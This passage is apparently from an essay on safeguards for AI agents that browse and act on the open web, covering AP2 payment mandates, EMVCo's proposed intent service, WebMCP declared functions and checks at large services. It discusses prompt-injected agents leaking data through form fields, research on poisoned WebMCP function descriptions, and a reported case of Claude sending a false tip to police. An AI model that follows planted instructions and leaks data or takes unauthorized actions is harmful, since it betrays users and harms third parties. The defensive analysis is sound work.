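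If the employee will be away when the agent makes a purchase, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand with constraints, such as a maximum price. The agent later creates a "closed" mandate for one purchase and signs it with its own key. The restaurant and the payment companies check the purchase against the constraints. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

AP2 also bars an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. But the specification relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it otherwise treats the agent as untrusted. To enforce such a limit without relying on the agent, the payment companies have to share a record of earlier purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases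 may be within the limit, and the fourth may exceed it even though the payment credential is still valid.

EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, proposes a shared service for this purpose. In September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for it and invited comments until the end of the month. The framework may lead to a specification. According to Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments*, EMVCo is also exploring ways to identify agents and to mark transactions as theirs, which would help services that can't distinguish an agent from its user.

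Even a perfect mandate covers only the purchase, so it wouldn't stop a stolen message from leaking through the "special requests" box. The signature also can't prove that the restaurant is genuine.

AP2 is still at an early stage. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* rated its adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat. Google created the protocol and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the move as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Mastercard contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, and the alliance is developing standards from both. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent as the evidence that lets a bank or merchant verify what the user approved without relying on a vendor's private logs.

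There are also many competing systems. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. Within a week, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported on another standard in development, whose backers include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart.

### Actions that a website declares

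WebMCP's named functions could make checks easier on other kinds of site, because software can read an action's details from the function's defined inputs.

The site can also mark a function as consequential. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends this for actions such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. The draft also lets a function request the user's input while it is running.

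These features support human confirmation, but they don't authorize anything at the service. The function runs in the page with the user's session, and the restaurant's server can't determine what the employee wanted from the mark or the defined inputs. A site could add an envelope check behind its booking function, but it would need the same check behind its ordinary "Book" button, because a misled agent could click that instead.

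Agents also rely on what the site writes about its functions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that their plans are highly sensitive to a function's name, description and read-only mark. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) identifies structural flaws in the draft's trust model that allow several kinds of attack. It proposes that the browser track who owns each function, so that a script on the page can't forge ownership.

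*WebMCP*, a draft by the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one under W3C's formal process. In May 2026, Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled a public trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated a full release in version 157. Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that details of the draft have changed repeatedly.

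But support is growing. In early November, an unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, listed trials in Chrome and Edge and full support in ChatGPT's desktop app, while Firefox and Safari had not settled their positions.

### Sites that offer none of this

An open-web agent will meet many sites with no mandates, detailed permissions or declared functions. A small restaurant's booking form, for example, may only email the owner. The agent also can't tell in advance which sites offer WebMCP functions, because software has to visit a site to find out (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

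An operator could forbid consequential actions on any site that lacks such checks, but that would probably rule out most of the restaurants in the dinner errand. If the operator makes exceptions for some sites, attackers can target those sites. Attackers can also build their own sites to collect stolen data, and they have no reason to block requests that the user never authorized. Checks at the service therefore protect users from misled agents only when the service is honest.

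Supporters of service-level checks can reply that agents take consequential actions at far fewer services than they read from. The agent may read a dozen sites to plan the dinner, but it sends email through one provider and pays with one card. The card issuer sees the amount and the payee whichever restaurant the agent picks. If email providers, payment companies and the large services that handle access approvals all checked agents' requests, they might prevent much of the worst harm, even if no restaurant changed its website.

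Small businesses may also get these checks from their suppliers. Under AP2, the restaurant must issue a signed checkout, but it can leave the verification to its payment processor. Southern (2026) reports in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare are putting WebMCP into live products. Shopify provides the software for many small shops, so one change there could reach more sites than years of persuading individual owners.

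Usage figures for Perplexity's Comet browser moderately support this argument. Email and shopping for goods were much more concentrated on a few sites than research was, but shopping for services and account management were less so. Across these four kinds of request and restaurant requests, weighted by how common each kind was, about 56% went to the five busiest sites for their kind. Covering that share would require checks at up to 25 services and would leave the other 44% uncovered.

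These figures are a rough guide because they count requests rather than consequential actions. Many shopping requests end with a price comparison, and much research involves only reading. Each request also counts for only one site, even if the agent read ten shops' pages and paid at one. Payments could therefore be more concentrated than shopping requests, especially when counted by payment company instead of by shop.

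The account figures are a bigger problem for the argument. When an agent changes a password or deletes an account on a site, there is no bank or email provider involved that could check the request. The same is true of public forms. Claude used no payment card, mailbox or account when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the restaurant takes bookings without a deposit, the colleagues' dietary requirements also go straight into its form, and only the restaurant's own service could refuse them.
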